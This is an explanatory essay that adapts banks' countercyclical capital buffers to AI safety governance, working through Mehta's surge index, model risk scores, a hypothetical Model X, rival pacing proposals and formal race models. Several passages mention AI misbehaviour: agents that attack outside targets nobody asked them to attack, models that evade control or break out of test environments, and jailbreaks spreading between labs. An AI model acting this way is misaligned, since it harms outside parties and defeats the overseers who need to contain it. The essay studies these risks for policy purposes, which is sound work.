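# Countercyclical safety buffers for AI: tightening safeguards when signs of fragility rise

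## How banks' countercyclical buffers work

A countercyclical safety buffer for AI would be a layer of safeguards, on top of a fixed minimum, whose required level rises when the AI industry shows signs of growing fragile and falls when those signs fade. The idea comes from bank regulation. Since 2010, international banking standards have included a countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), which is extra capital that banks must hold when risk builds up across the financial system and that a national authority can release in a downturn. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed it after the financial crisis that began in 2007. The buffer took effect in stages from 2016 and in full from January 2019, according to the committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* overview.

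### Capital, booms and busts

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes to others, mostly depositors and bondholders, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is roughly its capital. Capital is a form of funding, and Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity* against picturing it as cash that a bank has set aside. Capital absorbs losses because, when loans go bad, shareholders lose money before depositors do.

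In a boom, easy credit pushes up the prices of houses and other assets. Higher prices improve the collateral behind existing loans, defaults become rare, and profits add to banks' capital, so banks can lend more, which pushes prices up again. After some good years, risk models also give lower probabilities of default, which reduces the capital a bank must hold against a given loan. The Basel Committee accepted in *Basel III* (2010), the rulebook that introduced the CCyB, that some of this is unavoidable, because a requirement that separates risky banks from safe ones at a given moment will also change over time as measured risk changes. Regulators call such a requirement procyclical because it loosens in a boom and tightens in a bust, which makes both worse.

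A fixed capital requirement does its damage in a bust, when losses can push banks to shrink. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, give the example of a bank with $100 of assets and $6 of capital that must keep capital at 6% of assets. If it loses $2, it can return to 6% by raising $2 from investors, or it can stay at $4 of capital and cut its assets by about a third, to $66.67.

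This hardly matters when only one bank is in trouble, since its competitors can take over the borrowers it drops. When most banks have taken losses together, no one can take over those borrowers, so firms cannot get loans, and they cut investment and jobs. Banks that sell securities instead of cutting loans all sell the same ones, and prices collapse. The low prices reduce lending further, because once a distressed security is cheap enough to return 20% a year, a bank has little reason to make a new loan that returns less.

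Banks could avoid this by raising new capital in the bust or by holding more of it beforehand. Hanson and colleagues explain why banks tend to do neither on their own. Much of the value of new capital in a damaged bank goes to its existing creditors, so shareholders prefer to shrink the bank. Before a crisis, short-term debt is cheaper than capital, and banks ignore the harm their forced sales would do to others holding the same assets. Early in the 2007 crisis, some banks even kept paying large dividends and bonuses because a cut would have looked like weakness. Regulation that addresses this kind of joint failure, as well as the soundness of each bank, is called macroprudential.

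A higher fixed minimum does not solve the problem, because a bank cannot use capital that it must hold at all times. Economists illustrate this with a "taxi fable" in which a traveller reaches a station late at night and finds a single taxi, but the driver refuses the fare because the town requires one taxi to be waiting there at all times. Charles Goodhart defended the fable in an exchange with Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, *Misdiagnosing Bank Capital Problems* (2021). Kashyap, Rajan and Stein (2008) suggested a capital requirement that changes with conditions, for example 10% in normal times and 8% in a crisis.

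Lowering a capital requirement helps only if that requirement is what limits banks, and in a crisis investors often demand more capital than regulators do. Early in 2010 the four largest US banks had an average capital ratio of 10.7% on a measure for which the pre-crisis standard was 6%, so lowering that standard would have freed no capital. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the requirement in good times must exceed what investors demand in bad times. If investors demand 8% in bad times, and banks should be able to lose 4% of their assets without shrinking, the requirement in good times must be at least 12%. The CCyB has a much smaller range.

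### Where the buffer sits

Basel III sets capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe one. The Basel Committee requires banks to hold common equity, mainly common shares and retained earnings, of at least 4.5% at all times. A capital conservation buffer adds 2.5%, and the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) extends that buffer by up to another 2.5%. In the original design the CCyB rate is zero in normal times, but some authorities now keep it above zero even then (a positive neutral rate).

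A bank whose capital falls into the buffer range still meets the minimum and can carry on its business, but it must retain part of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The part it must retain grows as its capital falls. Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, when the CCyB is 2.5%, a bank needs common equity above 9.5% to pay out freely, and a bank at 8% must retain 60% of its earnings. If the authority cuts the CCyB to zero, the threshold drops to 7%, and the bank at 8% can pay out freely, provided that other instruments cover the rest of its capital requirements.

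### From credit data to a buffer rate

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives every country the same starting indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap. The Committee chose it from several candidates because the ratio of credit to GDP tended to rise well above its trend before the worst banking crises. The calculation has three steps.

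The first step is to calculate the ratio of credit to GDP, as a percentage. Credit means the debts of households and non-financial firms to any lender, including foreign banks and bondholders. The Committee wanted a broad measure because banks suffer in a bust from other lenders' loans as well as their own, and because a narrow measure would encourage credit to move to lenders it didn't cover. It left out government debt, which tends to fall in good times and would make the signal less clear.

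The second step subtracts the trend:

GAP = RATIO − TREND

A high ratio alone proves little, since credit tends to grow faster than GDP as a financial system develops. The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through an uneven series. If yₜ is the ratio in quarter t and τₜ is the trend, the filter picks the trend that makes this sum smallest:

Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ − τₜ₋₁) − (τₜ₋₁ − τₜ₋₂)]²

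The first term grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second when the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. Credit cycles last longer, so the Committee set λ at 400,000, which makes the trend bend very slowly. A boom of several years then shows up as a gap between the data and the trend, whereas a more flexible trend would have risen with the boom. The filter is also one-sided. It calculates the trend for each quarter using only the data up to that quarter, because an authority deciding in 2006 could not have known the figures for 2008.

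In the third step the gap becomes a suggested buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- with a gap of 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is zero;
- with a gap between 2 and 10, it is 2.5 × (GAP − 2) / 8;
- with a gap of 10 or more, it is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 lies halfway between the thresholds, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4 / 8 = 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of common equity.

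The Committee wanted the lower threshold to be low enough for the gap to cross it two or three years before a crisis, since banks get a year to raise the money, but high enough that the gap would stay below it in ordinary times. It wanted the upper threshold to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. Both thresholds are absolute numbers, so countries with small financial systems can have a proportionally larger boom before the gap reaches them. A gap of 10 points means that credit is 20% above trend in a country where the trend is 50% of GDP, but less than 7% above it where the trend is 150%.

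### Guided discretion

Each country names an authority, often its central bank, to set the buffer. Under an approach called guided discretion, the authority calculates the guide from the formula, uses it as a starting point for its own judgement, and publicly explains how it reached its decision. The Basel Committee warned in 2010 that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times", and its *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current version of the guidance, repeats the warning almost word for word.

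The credit-to-GDP gap widens when GDP falls, even if nobody has borrowed more, so a recession can look like a credit boom. The trend used to calculate the gap is a statistical estimate that is unreliable around turning points, and it doesn't measure how much debt an economy can bear. Authorities should therefore check the gap against other evidence, such as asset prices, surveys of credit conditions, the interest premium that risky borrowers pay, and borrowers' ability to service their debts. If the boom is confined to one sector, a narrower tool may work better, such as a cap on the size of mortgages relative to house values.

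An authority with this kind of discretion can always find a reason to wait. To guard against that, the Committee says authorities should review the data at least quarterly, publish the guide regularly and comment on their decisions at least once a year, though these procedures do not require them to act.

### Notice and release

An authority announces an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, so that banks have time to retain profits or issue shares. It can give less notice if it thinks that is necessary. A decrease takes effect immediately.

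Giving banks notice of a buffer increase can delay it until a crisis has begun. In the British figures that the Basel Committee used to illustrate the calculation, credit was 134.3% of GDP in the first quarter of 2006, against a trend of 128.1%. That gap of 6.2 percentage points gave a guide rate of about 1.3%. By the third quarter the gap had reached 10 points and the guide rate had reached its maximum of 2.5%. If the authority had then announced the maximum rate with a year's notice, the requirement would have taken effect in the third quarter of 2007, when, by the Committee's dating, Britain's crisis began.

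The same indicator cannot show when to release the buffer. Britain's gap kept widening after the crisis began, reaching 23.8 points in early 2009, so an authority that followed the formula would have held the buffer at its maximum throughout. Credit is slow to contract, partly because existing loans stay on the books, and in several countries GDP also kept growing for more than a year after the crisis began. Market prices react faster but raise false alarms. The premium on corporate bonds jumped after the dot-com boom, for example, but no system-wide banking crisis followed. The Committee found no variable reliable enough to prescribe, so it left the release to authorities' judgement. Under its guidance, an authority can lower the buffer in steps if risks recede without a crisis. If banks are taking losses, or trouble elsewhere threatens the flow of credit, the authority should act promptly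 and say how long it expects the release to last, because a bank that expects the requirement to return within months will not use the freed capital to lend.

Banks may use the released capital as they like, though supervisors can still stop them from paying it out to shareholders if that looks reckless. Coelho and Restoy (2024) point out in *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus* that a release can also fail if another supervisor offsets it. Many countries have a separate supervisor for individual banks that can set buffers bank by bank. In a downturn, that supervisor worries about solvency and may raise its requirements just as the macroprudential authority lowers the CCyB.

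### Reciprocity between countries

If a national buffer bound only domestic banks, foreign banks free of the extra cost would take over the lending, and the boom would continue. Basel III deals with this through reciprocity. The country where the borrower is located sets the rate, and the home supervisor of every foreign bank that lends there applies at least that rate to those loans. Reciprocity is mandatory among the Committee's members for rates up to 2.5% and voluntary above that.

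An international bank's buffer rate is therefore a weighted average of the rates in the countries where it lends. If 60% of a bank's private-sector lending, measured by its capital charge for credit risk, is in a country with a rate of zero and 40% is in a country with a rate of 2%, its buffer is 0.8% of all its risk-weighted assets. Each country keeps all its power over its own banks, so the arrangement depends on each home supervisor enforcing rates that other countries set.

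### Two aims

The buffer's main purpose is to ensure that, after a boom ends, banks as a group have enough capital to absorb their losses and keep lending without anyone doubting their solvency. The minimum capital requirement and the conservation buffer are meant to keep individual banks solvent. The countercyclical buffer's second aim is to slow the boom itself, which a higher requirement may do by making credit more expensive. The Basel Committee called this effect a "positive side benefit" and ruled out using the buffer to manage asset prices or the business cycle.

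The two aims require different evidence. A buffer improves resilience if banks have the capital when the bust comes and keep lending after the buffer is released. Evidence of restraint would be slower credit growth during the boom, once the requirement has gone up. By the Committee's own standard, a buffer that carried banks through the bust would count as a success even if it did not slow credit growth in the boom.

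### The four parts

Any countercyclical buffer needs an indicator that tracks the build-up of risk, a requirement that can be raised or lowered, a rule that sets the requirement based on the indicator, and a condition for release. For AI, the fragility indicator would be a measured quantity such as the speed of capability gains. The requirement would be the AI safety buffer, which consists of testing, isolation, audits or limits on rollout beyond the fixed minimum. The rule would tie the required level of safeguards to the indicator's readings, and the release condition would be the evidence an authority needs before letting developers return to the minimum.

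## Proposals for an AI version

Nobody has yet run a countercyclical buffer for AI, so it is not known whether one would work. The existing proposals show only how much of one a designer can specify in advance. The fullest design is in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a July conference paper that proposes AI counterparts to six Basel III mechanisms, including the countercyclical buffer.

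Mehta argues that AI lacks macroprudential rules. Company safety policies and government tests mostly apply to one model or release at a time, which leaves a gap when labs share a weakness. A jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards) might work on one lab's agents and then on similar agents at other labs before any lab could respond through its own review.

The system would first cover models that labs use internally for research, testing and production work, and would extend to public releases in a later phase. Labs usually deploy a model internally first, and the internal version is often the most capable. Most product regulation applies only once a model reaches the market. Labs also have the most direct control over internal use, which makes it a good place for a pilot.

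One half of the design is a reporting network. Labs' evaluators, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of models evading control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of specialists with a response plan ready, and would watch for the same problem at several labs, such as a jailbreak that works on two labs' models within one reporting period. Labs share base models, training data, cloud providers and staff, and Mehta compares these links to the loans and common holdings that connect banks. In the American version, two agencies in the Commerce Department would run the network. Neither has the legal power to demand such reports, so the plan begins as a voluntary pilot.

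The other half sets the safeguards, using three scores for each model and an index for the whole sector.

### Scoring a single model

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it turned out to be misaligned, that is, if it pursued aims its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. A is autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most agentic system yet seen in the sector. R is reach, the share of users and connected systems that the model could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores 1. Mehta compares ECAR to banks' risk-weighted assets, which are also estimates.

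Because the three factors multiply, a very capable model in a sealed environment scores close to zero. But its reach can grow quickly once engineers connect it to other systems. The coordinator would therefore rescore a model whenever its reach changed and apply a small minimum value of R to any model above a capability threshold.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent attacking a model to find its faults. It discounts the hours of testers who lack independence or access:

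CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

For each group of testers, h is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence and α is a weight for access. The illustrative access weights range from 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals to 0.2 for those who can only send it prompts. Government institutes often get narrower access than a lab's own staff, so a plain count of hours would overstate how rigorous the testing was. A model with few weighted hours needs a larger buffer because less is known about it, although Mehta notes that heavy testing does not make a model safe.

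The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and restrains its use of tools when testers give it hostile prompts and long tasks.

A high ECAR, or a low score on either of the other measures, would trigger stronger safeguards, such as isolation from networks, limits on tools, slower rollout and mandatory independent audits. Labs so large that their failure would endanger the whole sector would also face higher requirements, as the largest international banks do under Basel III.

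### Model X

Mehta works through an invented case. Model X is a research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, which about 400 researchers use inside a large lab. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has broad access to tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the lab's products. The point estimate is

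3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The buffer does not depend on this figure. Each factor has an interval, 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach, and the coordinator uses the upper ends:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it on the cautious figure but not on the point estimate. The aim is to discourage secrecy, since a lab that discloses less gets wider intervals. Model X is in the top tier because of the interval for reach, although Mehta attributes the result to partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widens the interval for autonomy. If autonomy were known to be exactly 0.70 and reach were at its upper end, the score would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, still in the top tier, so disclosing everything about the model's tools would not change its tier. The score would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well below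 the threshold, if reach were known to be exactly 0.15 and autonomy were at its upper end.

The testing record looks long until the weights come in:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

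The top tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. If only the weighted total counted, the lab could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, which may be why Mehta also requires an independent evaluation. The model scores 0.62 on robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because its refusals hold up against single hostile prompts but weaken over long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

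Model X may then send data only to approved destinations, and it loses its link to the production pipeline until an independent audit. It cannot gain new users or tools, and it must go through the independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders its tier. The thresholds are all illustrative, but unlike most proposals in this area, the example shows how inputs lead to specific controls.

### The Capability Surge Index

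The controls on Model X would stay the same in booms and lulls. The countercyclical part of the design is the Capability Surge Index, which measures how fast the combined ECAR of the leading models at the most important labs has changed over a recent period. Two faster inputs supplement it: whether models have crossed danger thresholds declared in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard agent tests. The coordinator would use guided discretion to tighten safeguards during surges and relax them in calmer periods, with the index in the role of the credit-to-GDP gap.

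Mehta expects a moving requirement to reduce racing during a surge, and argues that labs would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold. There is also a political argument that rules which visibly relax in quiet times are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

A formula turns the credit gap into a buffer rate, but Mehta gives none for turning the index into a level of safeguards. Mehta also doesn't say how to weight the inputs or what reading would count as a surge, and the period for measuring change could be anything from weeks to a few quarters. The paper contains no experiments and doesn't calculate the index for past years, so nobody can say whether the index would have risen before any known incident.

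A coordinator could fill in those blanks later. A worse problem is that ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the sector's leader. Mehta considers this moving reference point suitable for a macroprudential tool, and it does work for ranking models on a given day, but it fails to measure sector-wide growth. If every lab's models become twice as autonomous, the leader still scores 1, the others keep the same fraction of that score, and the index does not change.

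The index falls when a single lab pulls ahead in autonomy, although it should rise. Suppose three labs have models with equal compute, reach and autonomy, so that each scores 1 for autonomy and their combined ECAR is 3 units. If one lab then doubles its model's autonomy, that model still scores 1, the other two drop to 0.5, and the total falls by a third, to 2. The total would return to 3 only when the other labs caught up, so the index would reflect the surge late.

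The main measure can still detect growth in compute and changes in the labs' positions relative to one another. "Effective" compute usually includes an adjustment for better algorithms, which would capture some gains in capability, but Mehta gives no method for calculating that adjustment. The supplementary inputs would have to detect any general rise in autonomy. The credit gap avoids this problem because it compares a country's credit with the same country's past. A surge index could do the same by comparing autonomy and reach with their levels at a fixed date, if its designers accepted scores above 1.

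Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish real acceleration from competitive racing or from ideas spreading between labs, but argues that the credit gap cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy financial development either. In Mehta's view, the index only has to force a public, reasoned decision. This is a fair defence of a noisy indicator, but an indicator that can fall during a surge would give the coordinator a public reason to do nothing.

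### Ways the system could fail

Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important of the paper's seven failure modes. Labs gain from better scores even if their models become no safer. Banks have similarly picked favourable assumptions for the internal models behind their risk weights. The Basel Committee eventually barred banks from using their own models to bring risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. For AI, Mehta suggests using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, publishing the lab's own ECAR beside the standardised one, and giving outside auditors the right to check how assessors reached the scores.

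The rule could also set off the race it is meant to slow. A lab that expects heavier safeguards after a milestone may rush to cross it or hide its progress. To weaken these procyclical incentives, Mehta prefers requirements that rise gradually, based on past data, to requirements that jump at a fixed line. But requirements based on past data would adjust too slowly to a sudden leap, so the design also allows a single dangerous test result to trigger tighter controls immediately. This trigger is another fixed line, and it gives labs a reason not to look too hard for dangerous results.

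Large labs may capture the regulator by lobbying and by hiring its former officials. Conversely, a government could use the coordinator to spy on labs, demand secret access to their models or punish a company that has fallen out of favour. Mehta treats this as a limitation of any centralised design, and proposes that the law limit how reported data can be used and that the scheme expire unless legislators renew it. Compliance costs can also shield big labs from competition from small ones, so the requirements grow with a lab's capability and footprint.

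Strict rules may push work underground or abroad. To keep work from moving abroad, Mehta suggests common international baselines, mutual recognition between regulators, and export controls linked to compliance. Reciprocity, the strongest bank mechanism, is hard to copy for AI because it depends on where the borrower is. A foreign lab that uses a model only internally may have no customers in the country that raises its requirement, in which case that country has nothing to apply the requirement to.

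### Other rules that respond to progress

Many AI companies' safety policies already use capability thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes these thresholds as points where specific capabilities would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. The rule depends on what a model can do, so a lab that reaches a threshold in two months, with rivals close behind, faces the same requirement as a lab that took two years.

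In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a version for governments. Governments would set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Once a lab crossed a threshold, they would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP leaves open whether speed should be one of the triggers, which would make the rule more like one based on a fragility indicator.

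In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to go beyond a certain capability level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works). Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help define the level, along with other measurements. Further limits would follow.

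Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not propose a limit at that point. Defenders of the idea soon told critics it was not yet a specific proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the search for shared measures but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on pretraining loss.

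A common limit works like a gate. Because the best models keep getting better at prediction, a lab that passes one gate has only the next one ahead, and the scheme has no provision for lowering safeguards. Its advantage over the surge index is that labs can move on only after progress in safety, so a quiet year would not be enough.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing down more directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay called for outside evaluators with employee-like access to labs, similar to the supervisors who work inside banks. It also called for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and for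 governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five principles, two of which concern speed. One is a waiting period during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The other is a set of capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match (summarized in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

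Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the company to stop altogether, calculates that this would gain 84 days over six generations of models.

The waiting period has a fixed length, but its effect depends on the speed of progress. Sixty days is about a sixth of the cycle for a lab that produces a significantly better model once a year, and two-thirds for a lab that produces one every three months. The rule therefore slows fast progress more than slow progress, and there is no index to calculate or game. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of options published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a longer delay that works the same way. For AI research, labs could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group considers the rule's larger effect during fast progress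 an advantage.

Another of the AI Futures Project's options most resembles the surge index. Labs would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The government would adjust these shares using measurements of capability, again without a formula. The group explains that constant shares fit badly because they gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. This supports raising the requirement as models improve, but gives no reason to lower it afterwards.

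A requirement is a countercyclical buffer only if it rises and falls with an indicator. Adjustable compute shares could work that way. Of these designs, only the surge index tracks the speed of progress across the sector.

| Rule | What tightens it | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold (METR) | A model reaches a set level of dangerous ability | Nothing in the rule itself |
| Common limit (Pachocki) | Models reach an agreed capability level | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
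| Waiting period (Amodei) | A lab trains a significantly more capable model | The end of the period |
| Thresholds for pacing (Amodei) | Capability runs ahead of safety | Matching gains in safety and security |
| Compute shares (AI Futures Project) | The government raises them on measured capability | The government lowers them on the same measure |
| Surge index (Mehta) | Capability gains speed up across the sector | Gains slow down |

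### Where AI labs differ from banks

An auditor can check a bank's capital because its assets must equal its debts plus capital. No similar equation exists for AI capability, and Mehta accepts that "AI capital" is harder to verify than financial capital. Standard scoring tables would help assessors agree on Model X's reach, but the assessors could still all be wrong. Another difference is that bank capital absorbs losses after loans go bad, whereas an audit can only make an accident less likely and absorbs no losses once a model has escaped.

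AI risk also has no market price. A bank's lenders and investors keep reassessing how risky it is, and their demands can cancel out a regulator's release of the buffer. A lab's customers and suppliers do not reprice its risk. If a regulator relaxed a safety requirement, the change would probably take full effect, and there would be no price signal if it was a mistake. A share price is a poor substitute. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and a delay to the company's next model. But share prices reflect expected profits, and people who own no shares would bear much of the harm from a serious AI accident.

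AI capabilities change over weeks and quarters, while credit cycles take years. Mehta proposes measuring change over a much shorter period and letting a dangerous test result trigger tighter controls without waiting for the index. This would speed up the response, but it would not give a coordinator more time to judge the evidence. Bank authorities have months to do this, while a coordinator might have a few weeks to decide whether a jump in test scores was a real surge in capabilities or a quirk of the tests.

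The last difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. If buffers fail in finance, a central bank can still supply the financial system with large amounts of money. No equivalent exists for a misaligned system that has spread, and Mehta concludes that AI safety has to rely more on prevention. The framework does include emergency shutdown plans, modelled on the "living wills" that large banks write for their own failure, but these help only with copies of the model that the lab still controls.

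Mehta anticipates a harsher criticism, that the framework offers false assurance because it borrows the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work. Mehta replies that the design copies the function of the Basel rules rather than their form, and that pilot exercises will calibrate the metrics or prove them wrong. The exercises would stage an incident, such as a break-in or a surge in capability across several labs, and measure how quickly the coordinator sorts the reports and how many of the fixes labs adopt. This would test the response to a scripted surge, but not whether the index can detect a real one or whether surges come before harm. Testing that would require running the index on past data, as the Basel Committee did with the credit gap.

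### What could be relaxed, and when

Bank authorities release the buffer in a crisis to keep credit flowing. There is no similar reason to lower safeguards after an AI incident. If a model has broken out of its test environment, weaker isolation makes the next breakout easier. Mehta's framework therefore tightens safeguards after bad news and releases its buffer in calm periods, rather than in a crisis as bank authorities do.

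Limits on who can use a model may be an exception, because they also limit defenders. Amodei argues that well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. During a wave of AI-driven attacks, a regulator could have good reason to let the people who maintain hospital or power-grid software use a restricted model, while keeping every limit on what the model may do by itself. None of the proposals includes terms for relaxing access limits in this way.

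A slowdown in AI progress is a weaker reason to loosen safeguards than it seems, because models remain as capable as they were at the peak of the surge. Debt, by contrast, eventually shrinks after a credit boom as borrowers repay or default. A requirement tied only to the speed of progress would be lowest when labs were running more dangerous models than before the surge. A sound design would need a minimum requirement that depends on the level of capability and does not fall in quiet periods, plus a separate layer that rises and falls with the speed of progress.

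Rapid progress adds danger mostly because people know less about each new model. Testers have had less time with it, and safeguards that suited the last generation may not suit it. Time and testing can reduce that ignorance, so a regulator could relax only the safeguards that make up for a lack of them: waiting periods, caps on the number of users, and additional rounds of audit. The freeze on new users for Model X is one example. A regulator should not relax protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A lab should also keep a model with known dangerous abilities isolated, even if progress elsewhere has slowed.

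Anthropic's voluntary steps illustrate possible conditions for release. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Both conditions concern safety, but Anthropic decides for itself when it has met them. Outsiders can easily verify that the 14-day wait has ended, but that gives them no evidence about the model.

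An authority could instead publish a standard of evidence and let outside evaluators apply it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that even if it were safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, and nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, an authority that insisted on strong evidence would never release the buffer, which would in effect become a higher fixed minimum.

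Bank regulators give notice before raising the countercyclical buffer but can lower it at once. If AI safeguards can be loosened at all, an AI authority would have to do the reverse, tightening immediately and loosening slowly, one safeguard at a time, after tests. Some requirements would then stay in force longer than necessary, delaying useful work and giving labs more reason to hide their progress.

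Pressure to release the buffer may also be strongest when the buffer is most needed. The AI Futures Project prefers a legal cap on the risk that each lab may run, and suggests that the United States could relax the cap if China accelerated. It reasons that American caution achieves less if a less careful rival reaches the same capabilities first. Such a rule would still be procyclical, because it would loosen safeguards as the race intensified.

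## Formal models of races and moving requirements

The case for an AI safety buffer assumes, first, that competition weakens safeguards and, second, that a requirement that tightens as the race intensifies would preserve them better than a fixed one. Several mathematical models of AI races bear on the first assumption. None of them includes a regulator who adjusts a requirement in response to an indicator, so the closest theoretical evidence on the second assumption comes from models of banks.

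### The basic race

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

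A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, teams are nearly level, so skimping on safety can decide the race.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. With n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when

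s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, they choose full safety.

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

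### Why knowing the rivals can raise the danger

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, or to full safety if the lead is larger than e. This is the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. If the top two teams are tied, the leader takes no precautions. When e is 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.1.

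For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. Such a team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and close races remain fairly common. The bottom row shows the exception Armstrong and colleagues found, where enmity and μ are both low and public knowledge is safer than private.

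This is awkward for a public fragility indicator, because telling labs that they are closely matched could lead them to weaken the safeguards that the indicator is meant to protect. A single figure for the whole sector reveals less than a ranking, but there are only a few leading labs, and each can subtract its own contribution from the total. If there are only two labs, each can calculate the other's exact score this way.

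The result depends on the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this with a contest in which a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. In this model, public information leads rivals to compete less if it shows they are far apart, and to cut corners if it shows they are close.

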